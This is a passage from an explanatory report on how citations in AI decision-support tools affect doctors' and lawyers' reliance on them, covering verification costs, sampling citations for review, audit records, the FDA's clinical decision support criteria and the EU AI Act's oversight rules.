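However, switching was a reasonable policy, because CORA was right in 121 (84%) of the 144 disagreements where the physician saw support. Fok and Weld call the standard by which following wrong advice is always a mistake "outcome-graded reliance". They prefer "strategy-graded reliance", under which following advice is appropriate if it was more likely to be right than one's own judgment. By that standard, the physicians relied on CORA too little when they saw no support, since it was still right in 50 of those 75 disagreements.

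The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better on this test by accepting every answer. Accepting every answer would be a poor rule for a clinic, because the study drew only on the 45.5% of the original questions for which CORA judged that it had found enough evidence, and a clinic can't choose its questions this way.

The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so the gain may have come from the answers themselves or from a second chance to think. The researchers didn't control which citations seemed supportive. There were also only 23 cases, so the true share of physicians who would keep a correct answer in that situation could be from about 17% to 53%.

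Experience only partly protects against wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

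The format of the advice matters too. In the radiology experiment reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who received a standard AI answer scored 5.0 percentage points higher than those without AI, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The results in law are more encouraging. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 127 law students (LawNext, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). Each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval (Law Quadrangle, 2025). AI improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks. According to an earlier abstract of the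 paper, students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced some. This suggests that retrieval helped, but the two tools differed in other ways, and the trial didn't isolate the effect of showing sources.

### Making verification cheaper

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions when they make an answer cheaper to check than to work out from scratch. Suppose a reader needs time *S* to find an answer alone and time *V* to check a cited one, and the cited answer passes the check with probability *p*. If it fails, the reader has to start again. The tool then saves time only if

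*V* + (1 − *p*) · *S* < *S*, which means *V* < *p* · *S*

If finding the answer takes ten minutes and 80% of cited answers pass, checking has to take less than eight minutes to save time. An expert can probably check a short quotation shown in its paragraph that quickly, but may need longer for a link to a long guideline. In the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 14 of the 21 participants complained that checking the AI tools' answers created extra work. One said it would have been easier to go straight to the website.

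A partial aid can still help. Fok and Weld expect that showing 90% of the path through a maze would save enough effort to improve decisions. They also point out that a valid path proves the maze has a way out, but the maze may still have one if the path is invalid. Similarly, a claim may be true even if its citation fails a check.

Software can also make omissions easier to find. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) presents a prototype for lawyers who review summaries of sworn testimony. A language model first lists the key facts in the transcript, with page and line numbers. The interface then shows which facts the summary covers fully, partly or not at all, and flags weak citations. In one example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million, but the cited lines give only the amount.

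The transcripts average about 3,760 lines, so a list of missing facts could save a lot of reading. But the model that writes the list can miss a fact too, and Farzi and colleagues haven't tested whether lawyers find more errors with the prototype.

### Checking five claims out of twenty

Suppose an answer has 20 cited claims, two of them unsupported, and a doctor opens five citations at random. She misses both bad claims if all five citations belong to the 18 good ones. The probability that she meets at least one bad claim is therefore

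1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 45%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The probability that she meets both is C(18, 3) / C(20, 5) = 816 / 15,504, or about 5%.

| Citations opened | Meets at least one bad claim | Meets both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 15 | 95% | 55% |
| 19 | 100% | 90% |

The doctor can do better by checking all the remaining citations once she finds a bad claim. If she starts with five random citations, she would then find both bad claims 45% of the time instead of 5%. These figures assume that she recognises every unsupported claim when she opens its source. If she recognises only 70% of them, her chance of finding at least one among the first five falls from 45% to 32%.

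She can also choose which claims to check. Suppose five of the 20 determine the treatment, including the drug, the dose and the patient's history of bleeding. If the dose is unsupported, she will miss it 75% of the time by checking five citations at random, but she will always check it if she starts with these five claims.

If the expert checks the five important claims instead of five random ones, her chance of encountering at least one of the two bad claims is still 45%, provided they are equally likely to be anywhere in the answer. But the errors she misses matter less. Suppose an error in an important claim does ten units of harm and an error in any other claim does one. Two randomly placed errors do 6.5 units of harm on average. Checking five random claims leaves 4.9 units, while checking the five important ones leaves 1.5.

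A doctor should check the important claims, but an auditor measuring an organisation's overall error rate needs a random sample, because the important claims may be more or less reliable than the rest.

### What full effort cannot reveal

Even if the doctor opens all 20 citations, she won't see records that the search missed, such as the old discharge letter. She may also miss a conflict among the passages it found. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, tested 100 combinations of questions and document collections. In several, the answer was correct although the retrieved passages contradicted each other. A reader who saw only the answer and a citation that agreed with it would not know about the conflict. The paper's method compares the answer with everything retrieved and explains which passages support or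 contradict it. However, the same language model wrote and judged the answers, which may have biased the scores.

Reading a cited passage doesn't show whether the model used it, though readers can easily assume that it did. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, one participant described "the citation itself as an explanation" because it implied that the information came from that source.

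An expert cannot judge from one patient whether a 30% risk of stroke is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often patients given that estimate have strokes. Even 20 such patients would tell her little. If the true risk is 30%, she should expect six strokes, but she would see three or fewer about 11% of the time. Three is also the number she should expect if the true risk is 15%.

### The record a later audit needs

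An auditor can investigate some of these questions later if the hospital stores enough information when the system makes the prediction.

| What to store | What it lets the auditor do |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, its settings and its instructions | Run the same system again |
| The original question and every search query | See what the system looked for, including contrary evidence |
| The source collection, with each document's version, date and status | Check whether a guideline was current at the time |
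| Every retrieved passage, including uncited ones, with its rank and score | Find conflicts and evidence that the answer left out |
| The models and settings used for searching and ranking | Reproduce the search |
| The answer, its citations and the results of repeated runs | See how stable the prediction was |
| The sources the reviewer opened and any changes they made | Confirm that the review took place |

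González and Díaz give a useful example of the detail required. They report the language model's release (mistral-small-2603) and its temperature, which controls how much its output varies. They also name the encoder and the ranking model, and state that the search selected 15 candidates before ranking them again. The original question isn't enough for a system like CORA, which could rewrite its query and search up to three times before answering.

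A version number is useful only if someone can still run that version. Chanda and colleagues chose an open model for their study partly because a hospital can keep it unchanged on its own computers. They argue that hospitals can't keep a model at one version when they can use it only through a vendor's service.

Repeated runs on the same input help show whether a system's recommendation is stable. Suppose the system departs from its usual recommendation in 20% of runs. There is still about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that ten runs will all give the usual one, so a few matching runs don't prove stability. The hospital should do these runs when the prediction is made, in case the model is no longer available when the auditor arrives.

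### The FDA's rules on clinical decision support

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a doctor can review the evidence. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from device regulation, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 version.

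According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It is not intended to process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, such as patient records or guidelines.
- It is intended to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
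- It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

The four criteria are law, while the guidance is the FDA's non-binding interpretation of them. Software that fails a criterion remains a device and may need FDA review before sale, but failing doesn't make it illegal. A system that quotes guidelines to doctors can fit the criteria well, but one that analyzes scans can't qualify, however good its citations are.

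The FDA normally considers software that gives a single specific recommendation to fail the third criterion, but it now says it won't enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. A system that estimates the risk of a stroke over the coming year might therefore escape enforcement too. The FDA would still regulate software that predicted an event within the next 24 hours.

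Under the fourth criterion, the FDA judges whether a professional can review the basis for the software's recommendations. National Law Review reports that the agency will also consider how urgent the decision is and how much the software automates it. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends giving professionals information that includes the software's intended use, intended patients and inputs, and a plain-language account of how the algorithm works and how the developer validated it.

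The fourth criterion concerns what the software is intended to make possible, so it doesn't require proof that doctors open the sources or that the cited passages influenced the recommendation. Even opening the sources may not be enough, as the physicians' results with CORA showed.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes its main transparency and oversight duties on "high-risk" systems. These include medical software that needs an independent assessment under EU device law, and tools that help judges research facts and law. A research tool for private lawyers would not normally count as high-risk.

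Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that describe each system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by overriding its output, and helps them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Article 26 requires the organisations using these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

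Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and organisations that control these logs must generally keep them for at least six months. None of these articles specifically requires citations or a copy of every retrieved passage. A hospital could therefore keep the required logs and still lack much of what an auditor needs.

Under the 2024 text, these duties start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as tools for judges, and on 2 August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to as late as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The date that applies to a given system is in the current consolidated text of the Act.
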